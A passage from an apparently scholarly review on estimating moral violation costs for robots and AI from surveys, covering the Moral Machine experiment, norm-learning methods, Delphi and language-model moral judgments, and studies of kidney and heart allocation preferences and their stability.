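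The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, ran an earlier and much smaller poll and used the answers in a working robot. It asked what a robot delivering mail should do when someone else needs the lift and the two cannot safely share it. Eight people ranked four behaviours in each of twelve situations, as AJung Moon, one of the initiative's founders, describes in Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014). The robot could let the person go first, do nothing, insist on taking the lift, or explain its errand and ask whether the person was in a hurry. The situations varied in whether the mail was urgent, whether the person was already inside, and whether they were carrying something heavy, using a wheelchair or neither.

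When the mail was urgent, respondents most wanted the robot to explain and ask, and least wanted it to do nothing. When the mail was not urgent, they most wanted the robot to give way and thought insisting was worst. The person's situation did not change the top choice in either case. The team then trained a PR2, a two-armed research robot, by trial and error. The robot received its largest reward for choosing the behaviour that people had ranked most appropriate in a situation, and its largest penalty for choosing the least appropriate one, until it reliably chose the top-ranked behaviour.

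Eight people are too few to establish how robots should behave in lifts. Moon also told Motherboard, in *How to Teach Manners to a Robot*, that the robot could not recognise the situations by itself. A larger sample and better sensors would fix those problems, but the robot would still learn what amounts to a table with one best behaviour for each of twelve situations. It would have no norm strengths to apply to a new situation, such as a parent with a crying baby. When the mail was urgent, respondents preferred the one behaviour that postponed the conflict by getting more information, so we learn little from their answers about what the robot should do if the person is in a hurry too.

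### Teaching a community's norms to a robot

*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) proposes a procedure that identifies a community's norms, estimates how strong each one is, and then corrects those estimates using conflicts between norms. In one study of which norms people hold, 80 people looked at pictures of scenes such as a library or a restaurant and had a minute per picture to type what one is supposed to do there, or what one is not allowed to do. Of the ten most common prescriptions for each of eight scenes, 87.5% belonged to that scene only, compared with 46% of the prohibitions, so a robot could reuse many more prohibitions than prescriptions from one place to another.

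In a second study, 100 people saw a scene and decided whether each of 14 actions was prescribed or prohibited there. Half the actions came from earlier answers about that scene and half from answers about other scenes. Over 90% of people recognised the prescriptions from that scene, many more than had typed them unprompted. But they also accepted about half of the prescriptions from other scenes. Asking people to recognise norms finds more agreement than asking them to list norms, but it also picks up some that may not apply to the scene.

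Next, the researchers store each norm as a combination of a context, an action and a strength between −1 (strongest prohibition) and +1 (strongest prescription). Efficiency also gets a strength, perhaps 0.3, so the robot can weigh speed against politeness on the same scale. The robot then looks for a plan that achieves its goal at the lowest violation cost. For a robot assisting nurses, Malle and colleagues would add norms from training materials, hospital manuals and interviews.

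The robot then takes part in a "Norm-Learning Game". Someone describes a context and a task, the robot proposes a series of actions, and members of the community correct it. They can tell the robot that it has mistaken the context, is missing a norm, or has given a norm the wrong strength. For example, the robot might plan to walk into a patient's room because the door is open, and a nurse might reply that announcing itself matters more. The game begins in text and moves to virtual reality, where mistakes are harmless. That especially helps with prohibitions, which are hard to learn by observation. The robot would go to work in a real hospital only once people judged it reliable, and they would keep correcting it there.

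A correction like this is an answer to a conflict question, and by itself it shows only which norm is stronger. Suppose the robot had given entering promptly a strength of 0.6 and announcing itself 0.5. After the nurse's correction, announcing itself could have a strength of 0.61 or 0.95, and the two values could lead to different choices when announcing conflicts with, say, not waking a patient. Malle and colleagues suggest that teachers could also use the graded terms, from "suggested" to "required", but that again raises the question of what the numbers mean. As of 2020, they had tested the methods for collecting norms but not the whole procedure, so it was unknown whether robots taught this way would resolve conflicts as their communities want.

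### Norms for robots and norms for people

The pictures in these studies put participants in human roles, such as a waitress in a restaurant. If people hold robots to different norms, a robot that starts with norms taken from the participants' answers will have some wrong ones.

The best-known evidence for such a difference comes from an experiment published in 2015. A runaway train is about to kill four miners, and a repairman or a repair robot can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. Scheutz and Malle's *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* reports that 49% of participants thought it wrong for a human to divert the train, but only 13% thought it wrong for a robot. When the agent did nothing, 15% condemned the human and 30% condemned the robot. Participants seemed to expect a robot to sacrifice one person to save four.

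Later work supports a narrower conclusion. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) separates norm judgments, about what an agent may or should do, from blame, which also depends on the agent's reasons and whether they seem justified. The paper reanalyses data from the 2015 work, in which 73.5% of participants said a robot was permitted to divert the train and 65.4% said a human was. With 127 participants, that gap could easily be due to chance. In replications with more than 3,000 Americans, norms for humans and robots were indistinguishable, but people blamed robots more than humans for doing nothing.

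Komatsu and colleagues then tested a harder dilemma in the United States and Japan, in which saving the four miners meant opening a chute through which a worker would fall to his death. Americans again made no distinction between robots and humans, with 54.8% permitting a robot to open it and 56.8% a human. In Japan, 50.6% would permit a robot to open it and 39.7% a human, and an earlier Japanese sample had shown a gap of similar size. Across both countries, average blame for doing nothing was 23.7 for a robot and 14.3 for a human, on a slider from no blame to the most blame possible. The analysis left out people who had refused to treat a robot as a proper target of moral judgment, about a quarter of the Americans and a fifth of the Japanese who read about one.

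The distinction matters when turning survey answers into violation costs. A designer who used blame as the cost would set the cost of inaction about 1.7 times as high for a robot as for a human. Yet overall, the same participants showed no reliable difference in what they would permit the robot and the human to do. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to imagine why a human would hesitate, which gives them a reason to excuse the human without holding the robot to a different norm.

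Even the difference in blame between robots and humans depends on how the study is set up. When Scheutz and Malle described the single miner's death as the means of slowing the train, 199 participants judged robots and humans similarly. The order of the questions also mattered. A human's inaction was called wrong by 14% of participants who judged it first and 35% of those who had just judged a robot's. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz added drawings of the agent, and the difference in blame appeared for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanoid one.

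These dilemmas all offer a choice between acting and doing nothing, so people may dislike idle robots rather than want robots to save the larger number. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, removed inaction as an option. Two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and a lifeguard, human or robot, has time to save either the pair or the fisherman. In the first of eight experiments, with 216 Finnish speakers, approval of a robot's decision was about one point higher on a seven-point scale when it saved the fisherman. For a human lifeguard, the gap was 0.3 points and could have been chance. When everyone was equally innocent or equally at fault, people preferred saving the larger number.

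*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports, from more than 80 randomised experiments, that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. The findings of Sundvall and colleagues do not fit this well, because people held robots more strictly to whichever norm was most prominent in the case, and not always to saving the most lives. The robot's appearance also had a different effect than in the mine. In one of their experiments, people judged a humanlike robot that could think for itself more harshly than a simple drone, whereas in the mine it was the mechanical robot that they judged differently from a human.

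For ordinary household norms, surveys about human conduct are probably a fair starting point, since even in life-and-death cases Americans mostly considered the same actions permissible for robots and humans. But this match may not hold in Japan, or for robots of every appearance. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by asking about robots from the start, and the Norm-Learning Game would expose some mismatches because participants judge a robot's own plans. With either method, it is safer to show respondents the robot that will do the work and ask what it should do, rather than how much they would blame it afterwards.

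## Models that predict which of two wrongs people judge worse

Ratings such as Malle's put norms in order, but a machine cannot add them up. To get numbers that it could add, researchers often ask people which of two breaches is worse and then run the logistic choice rule backwards. The rule turns a difference in cost into a probability, so its inverse turns an observed share of people into a difference in cost. If a share $p$ of people judge breach X worse than breach Y, then with $\beta = 1$

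$$C(X) - C(Y) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose 76% of people judge X worse than Y, and 60% judge Y worse than Z. The gaps in cost are ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.15 and ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. X's cost is therefore 1.56 higher than Z's, and the rule predicts that 83% of people will judge X worse than Z. Researchers can make this prediction without asking about that pair, which greatly reduces the number of questions needed when there are many breaches. They can also ask about the pair to test the method. If 95% judged X worse than Z, no single set of costs would fit all three answers.

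The gaps do not fix a zero point, and a machine that faces risks needs one. If Z's cost is 0, then Y's cost is 0.41 and a 50% chance of X has an expected cost of 0.78, so the machine should commit Y rather than risk X. If Z's cost is 1, the gaps and predicted choices stay the same, but Y's cost is 1.41 and a 50% chance of X has an expected cost of 1.28, so the machine should take the risk. It is hard to fix the zero by asking people to compare each breach with no breach at all, because nearly everyone would give the same answer, and the formula's result grows without limit as $p$ approaches 100%.

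### Agreement or gravity?

That difficulty is part of a wider doubt about the method, that the gap measures how widely people agree that one breach is worse rather than how much worse it is. Suppose 99% of people think it worse for a robot to arrive two minutes late than one minute late. The gap is 4.6, four times the gap between X and Y, although the two breaches differ by only a minute. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, raise the same objection to a parallel study that turned choices between kidney patients into weights. They say that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society.

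The usual way to measure how much worse people judge one wrong than another goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 "law of comparative judgment". People sense only roughly how bad each wrong is, so they often disagree about which of two is worse when the difference is small, and rarely when it is large. The level of agreement then shows how large the difference is relative to the error in people's judgments.

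This works only if the error is about the same size in every comparison. One minute late and two minutes late differ in a single respect, so people make few errors when comparing them. Comparing a broken promise with an invasion of privacy is much harder, and even a big difference in gravity might produce only 76% agreement. The fitted gaps are therefore most believable among comparisons of similar difficulty. A split of 76% to 24% may also mean either that everyone wavers, as the reply assumes, or that there are two camps who are each quite sure. In the second case, the split measures the sizes of the camps but not how big a difference either camp sees between the two wrongs.

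Researchers can avoid part of the problem by varying the number of breaches in each comparison. If people are evenly split on whether one broken promise or four late arrivals is worse, the two have equal violation costs whatever the value of $\beta$, because equal costs give a probability of one half at any level of error. This gives an exchange rate between the breaches without treating wide agreement as a sign of a large difference in cost, but it still assumes that four late arrivals are four times as bad as one.

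### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the largest collection of paired moral choices, which comes from a website about self-driving cars. Visitors chose whether a car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve. Either way, it would kill one group of characters and spare another. Each group had one to five members drawn from 20 types, including a girl, an elderly man, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog.

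A session had 13 dilemmas. Two dealt with each of six factors (species, number of lives, age, gender, fitness and social status), and one was entirely random. The site also randomised which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Because these nine factors varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each. They collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

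The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. Awad and colleagues report each effect as a difference in probability. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, a split of about 75% to 25%, which is a gap of 1.1 in the formula above. Like any such gap, it measures how reliably people chose to spare the young, not how much more they valued a young life.

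The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women. The preference for pedestrians who cross legally was about equally strong in all three clusters.

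Differences between individuals mattered less. Among the 492,921 respondents who answered questions about themselves, age, education, gender, income, politics and religion slightly changed the strength of some preferences but did not reverse any.

The respondents chose to visit the site, and they probably resemble internet-connected early adopters of self-driving cars more than they resemble the general populations of their countries. A more important limit for estimating violation costs is that every outcome in the dilemmas was certain, while decisions in real driving almost always involve risks. The answers do not show how people would compare a 10% chance of killing a pedestrian with a 30% chance of killing a passenger.

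### One set of weights from millions of choices

Noothigattu and colleagues used these choices to build a system that could decide for a car in an emergency when no technical measure could avoid the dilemma and no legal rule could settle it. They started with 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people. They described each outcome by 22 features: the number of characters of each of 20 types, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. They added the total number of characters as an extra feature.

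Next, they fitted a separate linear model to each voter. If $x$ and $z$ are the lists of features of two outcomes, and $w_i$ is the list of weights for voter $i$, the model says

$$P(x \text{ over } z) = \Phi\big(w_i \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic curve. They then averaged the 1.3 million lists of weights into one summary model. (Whether a plain average is fair to people who disagree is a separate question.) In an emergency, the car would score each available outcome with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score.

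Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this last step is close to a vote. They treat the summary model as a population whose rankings vary at random around the average. If this population votes under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and under which extra support never hurts an option, the outcome with the highest score wins or ties for first place. The car therefore doesn't need to run 1.3 million models in a split second, and its designers don't need to choose between the common voting rules.

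A test of the system compared its choices in 3,000 cases with a simulated vote among the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% of the time when there were ten, so averaging loses little. Because both sides of the comparison rely on the same fitted models, the test doesn't show that the system chooses what people would choose.

Those models are unreliable, since 14 choices per voter are too few to determine more than 20 weights. In tests with artificial voters and only ten features, models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time when fitted to 30 choices per voter and 92.4% of the time when fitted to 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across voters. They also mention a related project on distributing donated food, where many participants answered up to 100 questions and the models predicted about 90%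 of their choices. They call the car's decisions "credible", but *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that a credible decision need not be ethical.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) makes up for the shortage of answers per person by using everyone's answers to help estimate each person's weights. Its hierarchical Bayesian model treats each person's weights as a random draw from a bell curve around a group norm, and estimates the norm and the individual weights together. It also estimates which weights tend to go together. Suppose someone always spares infants but has never had to decide about a pregnant woman. The model starts from the group's weight for pregnancy and raises it for this person if people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnancy highly.

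The model also has fewer weights to learn because it describes the characters using 18 abstract features. A female doctor, for example, counts as both female and a doctor. Kim and colleagues fitted the weights to eight choices from each of up to 128 people, then predicted each person's other five choices. The model's accuracy rose as they added people. It was more accurate than a version that gave everyone the same weights and one that treated each person as unrelated to the rest, which could not improve as more people were added.

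They also found, in a sample of 22,451 judgments by 1,727 Americans, that people took longest over choices for which the model's prediction was close to 50–50. This supports Thurstone's account, since it suggests that many near-even predictions reflect hesitation and not just disagreement between people who are each sure. But a fast answer shows that a difference is obvious, and even a small difference can be obvious. People would presumably be quick to say, for example, that being two minutes late is worse than being one minute late.

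### What adding up weights misses

All these models add up a weight for each feature. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) checked how much that leaves out by comparing simple models with a neural network on 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. The network can learn any combination of features but does not explain its predictions.

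| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| A weight for each type of character | 71.9% |
| Both together | 75.6% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Always predicting the majority's choice in each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is a ceiling, because about one decision in five went against the majority. The combined model comes within 1.2 percentage points of the network, which suggests that simple addition misses very little. But the combined model mispredicted the majority's judgment in a whole class of dilemmas.

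To find the model's mistakes, Agrawal and colleagues first looked at where its predictions differed most from the data, but the largest difference was probably a fluke. In that dilemma, 99% of 649 people chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats, whereas in 44 similar dilemmas only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans. The researchers then looked at where the model differed most from the network, whose predictions smooth out such flukes.

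Many of the largest differences came from dilemmas in which the car could stay on course and kill a person who was crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal that was crossing legally. The model added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for crossing illegally, and the sum outweighed the person's advantage over the animal. Critics of weights warn that lesser considerations can add up this way to more than a human life. In one such dilemma, the model predicted that 70% of people would kill the person, but only 30% did. Agrawal and colleagues fixed this by adding an extra weight for saving humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals. They then had to make an exception for criminals. A new experiment supported the exception, as people saved criminals over dogs 11% to 28% less often than they saved other humans.

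Another exception concerns children. In an additive model, adding the same adult to both sides of a choice between a girl and an old woman makes no difference. It made little difference to people either, except when the girl's side was crossing illegally. People then held the crossing against that side more if it included an adult. A plausible explanation is that people excuse a child who breaks a traffic rule but not an adult who does. A follow-up experiment tested this in four versions and found the effect in three. How heavily illegal crossing counts against someone thus depends on who is crossing, so a model cannot represent it with a fixed weight.

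After several rounds of such corrections, an additive model with extra terms predicted 76.8% of choices, as many as the network, and a person could still read its weights. The corrections raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, but they reversed the model's prediction when the choice was between killing a person and killing an animal. Helou and colleagues' driving weights had the same weakness. They matched the crowd about as often as a rulebook did, but still favoured hitting a pedestrian. Overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the violation costs behind the predictions are right.

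### Language models that predict verdicts

Models of this kind need a list of features in advance, and most moral situations do not come with one. A language model can work from a description in words. The best-known attempt is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes its later form. The researchers trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, mostly made by educated white Americans. Delphi answers that killing a bear is wrong, that killing one to save a child is okay, and that killing one to please a child is wrong.

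Delphi matched people's verdicts on 92.8% of situations that were not in its training data, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Part of that lead probably comes from practice with this dataset's way of labelling, because the older GPT-3's score rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when it was given some examples. Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi on 259 situations in which extra details changed people's judgment. Its verdict always moved in the right direction, but by the right amount only 74.5% of the time.

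Violation costs need accurate amounts, and Delphi's verdicts are too coarse to provide them. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi labelled spending on Christmas presents for one's children "okay" at both $15,000 and $15 million, and "wasteful" only at $15 billion. An early version also ranked pairs of actions by acceptability, which is closer to choosing between wrongs, but even perfect rankings would give only an order, not a cost. That version ranked stabbing someone "with a cheeseburger" as more acceptable than stabbing someone "over a cheeseburger", an example that Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, criticise as ambiguous. The public demo later dropped the ranking feature.

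Talat and colleagues object more broadly that Delphi's training data mix several kinds of judgment. For example, it labels drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "it's bad", though this is unwise rather than immoral. They also argue that short descriptions leave out context that could change the verdict. In their view, a system that labels actions wrong is prescriptive even if its makers only meant to describe opinion, and an average of opinions cannot replace the debate through which people revise their norms. Mixing judgments is the most serious of these problems for estimating violation costs, because a weight fitted to such verdicts would combine danger to oneself, bad manners and moral wrongs in one number.

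Jiang and colleagues accept some of the criticism. They tested Delphi on whether 213 groups of people have various human rights, and its answer was no in 1.3% of cases, most often for poor people and people from regions in conflict. Delphi also gives wrong answers to odd questions that people rarely get wrong, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. The researchers recommend combining learned verdicts with explicit moral rules, and have built a trial version that does so.

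Newer general-purpose models come closer to the crowd's judgments without special training. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 75 versions of language models Moral Machine dilemmas and measured how far their nine preferences were from those of the human respondents. The distance fell by about 21% for every tenfold increase in model size. Models that reason at length before answering were closer still, especially smaller models. Size accounted for only about half of the variation, and the sizes of closed models were outside estimates.

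Models' accuracy on contested cases matters more for costs, because the logistic rule derives the gaps between costs from how people split. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge each other's behaviour. It compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did, over repeated runs. The best single models were off by 25 percentage points on average, and a panel of several models by 22. The models did well where people agreed, but where people were evenly split, the error was about 30 points for the panel and 34 for the GPT models, which often kept answering "acceptable".

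*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) also found that language models choosing between patients tend to settle on one answer even where people persistently disagree. Training on a small number of human decisions made the models express more indecision, but not always in the right cases. This uniformity would defeat any attempt to save money by fitting violation costs to a model's answers instead of people's. When people split evenly, the gap between the two costs is zero, but a model that gives the same answer every time implies an infinite gap. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that some small models look as undecided as people only because their answers are partly random.

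Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may reproduce the splits better. Even then, a model could match people's verdicts for different reasons. Machidon (*Agreement Is Not Alignment*, 2026) collected verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 items. The models often agreed with the majority's verdict but gave different weight to grounds such as harm, respect and keeping promises. If people condemn a lie because it breaks a promise and a model condemns it because it hurts someone, they will agree about that lie but disagree about one that breaks a promise without hurting anyone. Few evaluations would detect this difference. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that they mainly test whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen cases.

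### From a verdict to a usable cost

A machine can use a violation cost if it can multiply the cost by a probability and add it to other costs, but it can't do either with a predicted verdict about which of two wrongs is worse. For example, a prediction that 83% of people judge X worse than Z isn't enough for a robot to determine whether to accept a 10% chance of X to avoid Z, or whether one X is worse than three Zs. To get costs that work this way, researchers have to ask people how much of one wrong they would accept to avoid a given amount of another.

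Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked people to compare the overall results of two systems for allocating donor hearts in the United States. Earlier studies asked which of two patients should come first, an approach that Zilberstein and colleagues argue confuses means with ends. In one example, one system gave recipients an average of 0.7 more years of life per donor heart than the other and had higher one-year survival on the waiting list (67.4% compared with 53.5%). But under that system, a smaller share of patients from disadvantaged communities received a transplant (57.2% compared with 62.6%). The other measures were the overall transplant rate, the rate for patients who are biologically hard to match, and the distance that hearts travel.

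Each answer rules out every set of weights that would have led to the opposite choice. The algorithm then picks a new comparison that cuts through the middle of the remaining sets. If the weights are still too uncertain after 30 questions, it switches to a slower procedure that is guaranteed to narrow them down as long as the person answers consistently. The 26 participants needed about 40 questions each. The method never uses the share of people who agree, so an obvious but trivial difference cannot produce a large violation cost.

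On average, years of life received a weight of 0.37, survival on the waiting list 0.28, the overall transplant rate 0.12, the transplant rates for hard-to-match and disadvantaged patients 0.10 and 0.09, and distance 0.04. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and the weights are the rates of exchange between them, so improving years of life by 10% of its range is worth as much as improving waiting-list survival by 13% of its range. The weights can be reused only with the same ranges, because widening a measure's range raises its weight even if people's values stay the same.

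Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy to score as high as possible under these weights and tested it in a simulation based on records from 2019. It achieved 95% of the best score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current American policy. Most of the improvement did not depend on the exact weights, since a policy that gave each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life reached 92%. The learned weights mainly changed who benefited, raising the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients from 60.8% under the years-of-life policy to 66.2%.

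The participants came from academic communities, so the weights are weak evidence of what patients or the public want. The participants also differed a good deal. The weight they gave to waiting-list survival averaged 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

The researchers checked the weights by asking each participant ten more questions. The person's own weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% without those marked "too close to call". Language models given the participants' earlier answers and written explanations did no better. Among the 13 people who gave explanations, the weights predicted 82.3% of answers and the best language model 79.2%, a difference of about four answers in 130. When the tolerance for near-ties was raised to 0.1, the weights fitted 91.2% of all the answers, so most of the misses were close calls. Some of those may be due to errors in the weights, and others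 may be choices the same person would have made differently on another day.

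## Whether stated moral choices are stable and mean what models assume

Turning survey answers into weights assumes that a person has a priority that stays the same from day to day, that the answer expresses it, and that a formula such as a weighted sum can represent it. If any of these assumptions is false, a model may fit the answers well and still learn the wrong costs.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

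Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, dependants, drinking and time on the waiting list. There were ten sessions of 60 questions each over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed responses from the 19 and 52, respectively, who answered at least half of the questions.

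On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the most disputed pairs, they departed from it 10% to 14% of the time, according to the paper's detailed results (the abstract gives 10% to 18%). Two answers from the same person differ more often than a single answer departs from the usual choice. For example, someone who picks patient A 17 times out of 20 departs from the usual choice 15% of the time, but two of that person's answers drawn at random differ 27% of the time. The averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report suggest that two answers to a disputed pair in the larger study would differ about a fifth of the time, which a survey that asks each question only once cannot detect.

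Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change under 2% of them. They also took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair). The closeness of the two patients' scores mattered more. When the researchers fitted weights to each person's choices, people were steadier on disputed pairs where their own weights put the patients further apart. That result is partly circular, because the fit included the repeated pairs, and wavering on a pair pulls its two scores together. But Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, fitted the weights only to the other pairs and found the same link among 404 people. In their study, average departures from the usual choice ranged from 6% to 20%.

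This is roughly what the logistic choice rule predicts, because under that rule people waver when the violation costs are close. Wavering is therefore compatible with a fixed priority. A priority that itself changed would be a more serious problem.

To look for such changes, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, while models of an artificial participant who followed a strict ranking without error agreed on 89%. The researchers take the gap as evidence that people change how they decide, but this evidence is weak because models of a person with fixed weights who wavered on close calls would also agree on less than 89% of pairs.

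The follow-up better distinguishes drift from noise, because noise alone would not make sessions that are further apart agree less. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement did fall as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was only −0.12. The drift was clearest among the 153 participants who were least consistent on both measures. For them, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate at predicting later choices. Priorities therefore seem to drift a little over a week or two on average, and noticeably in some people. No participant in these studies had a patient's or a doctor's stake in the answer, and changes over months or years could be larger.

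Like kidney choices, judgments about sacrificial dilemmas can change when people are asked again. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then repeated the questions about a week later. On a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not", 49% of the ratings changed. An average of 14% crossed the midpoint, ranging from 8% to 20% across dilemmas, and these ratings moved by an average of 3.6 points. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one judgment.

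Only a minority of the reversals seem to come from people thinking again and finding a better answer. A reasoned change should last, but when 241 of the participants returned for a third round, those who had changed once were more likely to change again. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about a dilemma accounted for under a fifth of the reversals.

### When people would rather not choose

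A stable answer can still mislead if the question leaves out the answer a person wants to give. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program self-driving cars. Of those who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. The formula that turns shares into costs gives a gap of 1.96, which looks like a strong priority, but the forced question varied only gender, so even a slight preference could decide the answer. Other participants could also choose to treat the two groups equally, and 97.9% did. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every feature except the number of lives.

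Bigman and Gray argue that the Moral Machine had the same flaw. The Moral Machine team replied in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that the dilemmas always varied at least two factors, so a visitor who wanted cars to ignore age could ignore it when choosing. They also object that the new option spoke only of treating lives equally, while the others spoke of killing one group to save another. The same policy could be described as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people."

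The wording affected some answers, but the forced choices about gender still did not reflect what most people wanted. In a second study with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray rephrased the option so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring gender was still 92.6%, and for ignoring social status 84.7%. The result for law-breaking changed, with 53.1% now wanting the car to spare people who obeyed the law.

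The reply also reports data from sliders that let Moral Machine visitors state their priorities directly, where the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 visitors, the midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age, number of lives, species or crossing legally. Each slider started near the position implied by the visitor's earlier choices, which may have kept some answers close to it. Even so, visitors whose choices had favoured high-status people moved the social status slider towards equal treatment.

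The two teams agree on more than their exchange suggests, because neither set of direct answers supports giving a machine weights for gender, fitness or status. Age remains in dispute, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted equal treatment, while the slider data lean towards the young. "Treat equally" is also too vague for a car to follow, because drawing lots and staying on course whoever was in the way would both count as equal treatment but would kill different people.

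People who decline to choose between two options do not necessarily think them equally good. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, and let only one group answer "flip a coin". The group without the coin option chose the more popular patient in 83% of answers. The group with it gave 581 answers for the more popular patient, 74 for the less popular one and 275 for the coin. If the coin meant a tie, splitting the coin answers evenly between the patients should reproduce the 83%, but it gives 77%. Excluding the coin answers gives 89%. To get 83%, about 71% of them would have to go to the more popular patient.

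Many of these people seem to have favored one patient without thinking that this preference should decide who gets a kidney. When the only difference between two patients was that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, participants overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker if they had to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin if they could. In a second survey, the best explanation for choosing the coin flip varied from person to person. Some people chose it when the patients seemed closely matched, and others when both seemed highly deserving.

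In six studies with 719 people, reported in *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that the format of a question can reverse which of two acts people judge more moral.

### Do hypothetical answers match conduct?

When the Moral Machine ran, there were no real choices about self-driving cars to compare with the stated ones. Experiments with smaller stakes suggest that stated and real choices match poorly. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) had people decide whether to give one mouse an electric shock or let five others receive it. The shock was fake, but participants did not know that. People who only imagined the situation were twice as likely to refuse to shock the single mouse as people who faced it, and answers to other hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what people did when they faced it.

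In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall and colleagues let people keep money if someone else received shocks in return. People kept more than hypothetical answers had suggested. Describing the situation more fully brought the hypothetical answers closer to what people did, which is an argument for using detailed scenarios rather than one-line dilemmas.

Conduct is not always the better guide. Someone who says that sparing another person pain should come before money, and then takes the money, may still hold the norm but have given in to temptation. In that case, a machine meant to respect the community's norms should probably follow the statement. The experiment with the mice involved no such temptation, and the people who acted may have better understood what was at stake. Researchers need to know why words and conduct differ before they can decide which to learn from.

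### What a weighted sum leaves out

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans, who explained their choices about kidney allocation aloud. Half used thresholds or otherwise gave a feature uneven weight. Some cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many, because they thought losing a parent was terrible whether there was one child or two. Several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, the point at which they thought life on dialysis became dangerous.

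Suppose someone choosing between patients gives 2 points for a first dependant and nothing for a second. The best-fitting straight line through the values for zero, one and two dependants gives 1 point for each dependant. A model with that weight would undervalue the first dependant and favour a patient with two dependants over a patient with one, which the person never intended.

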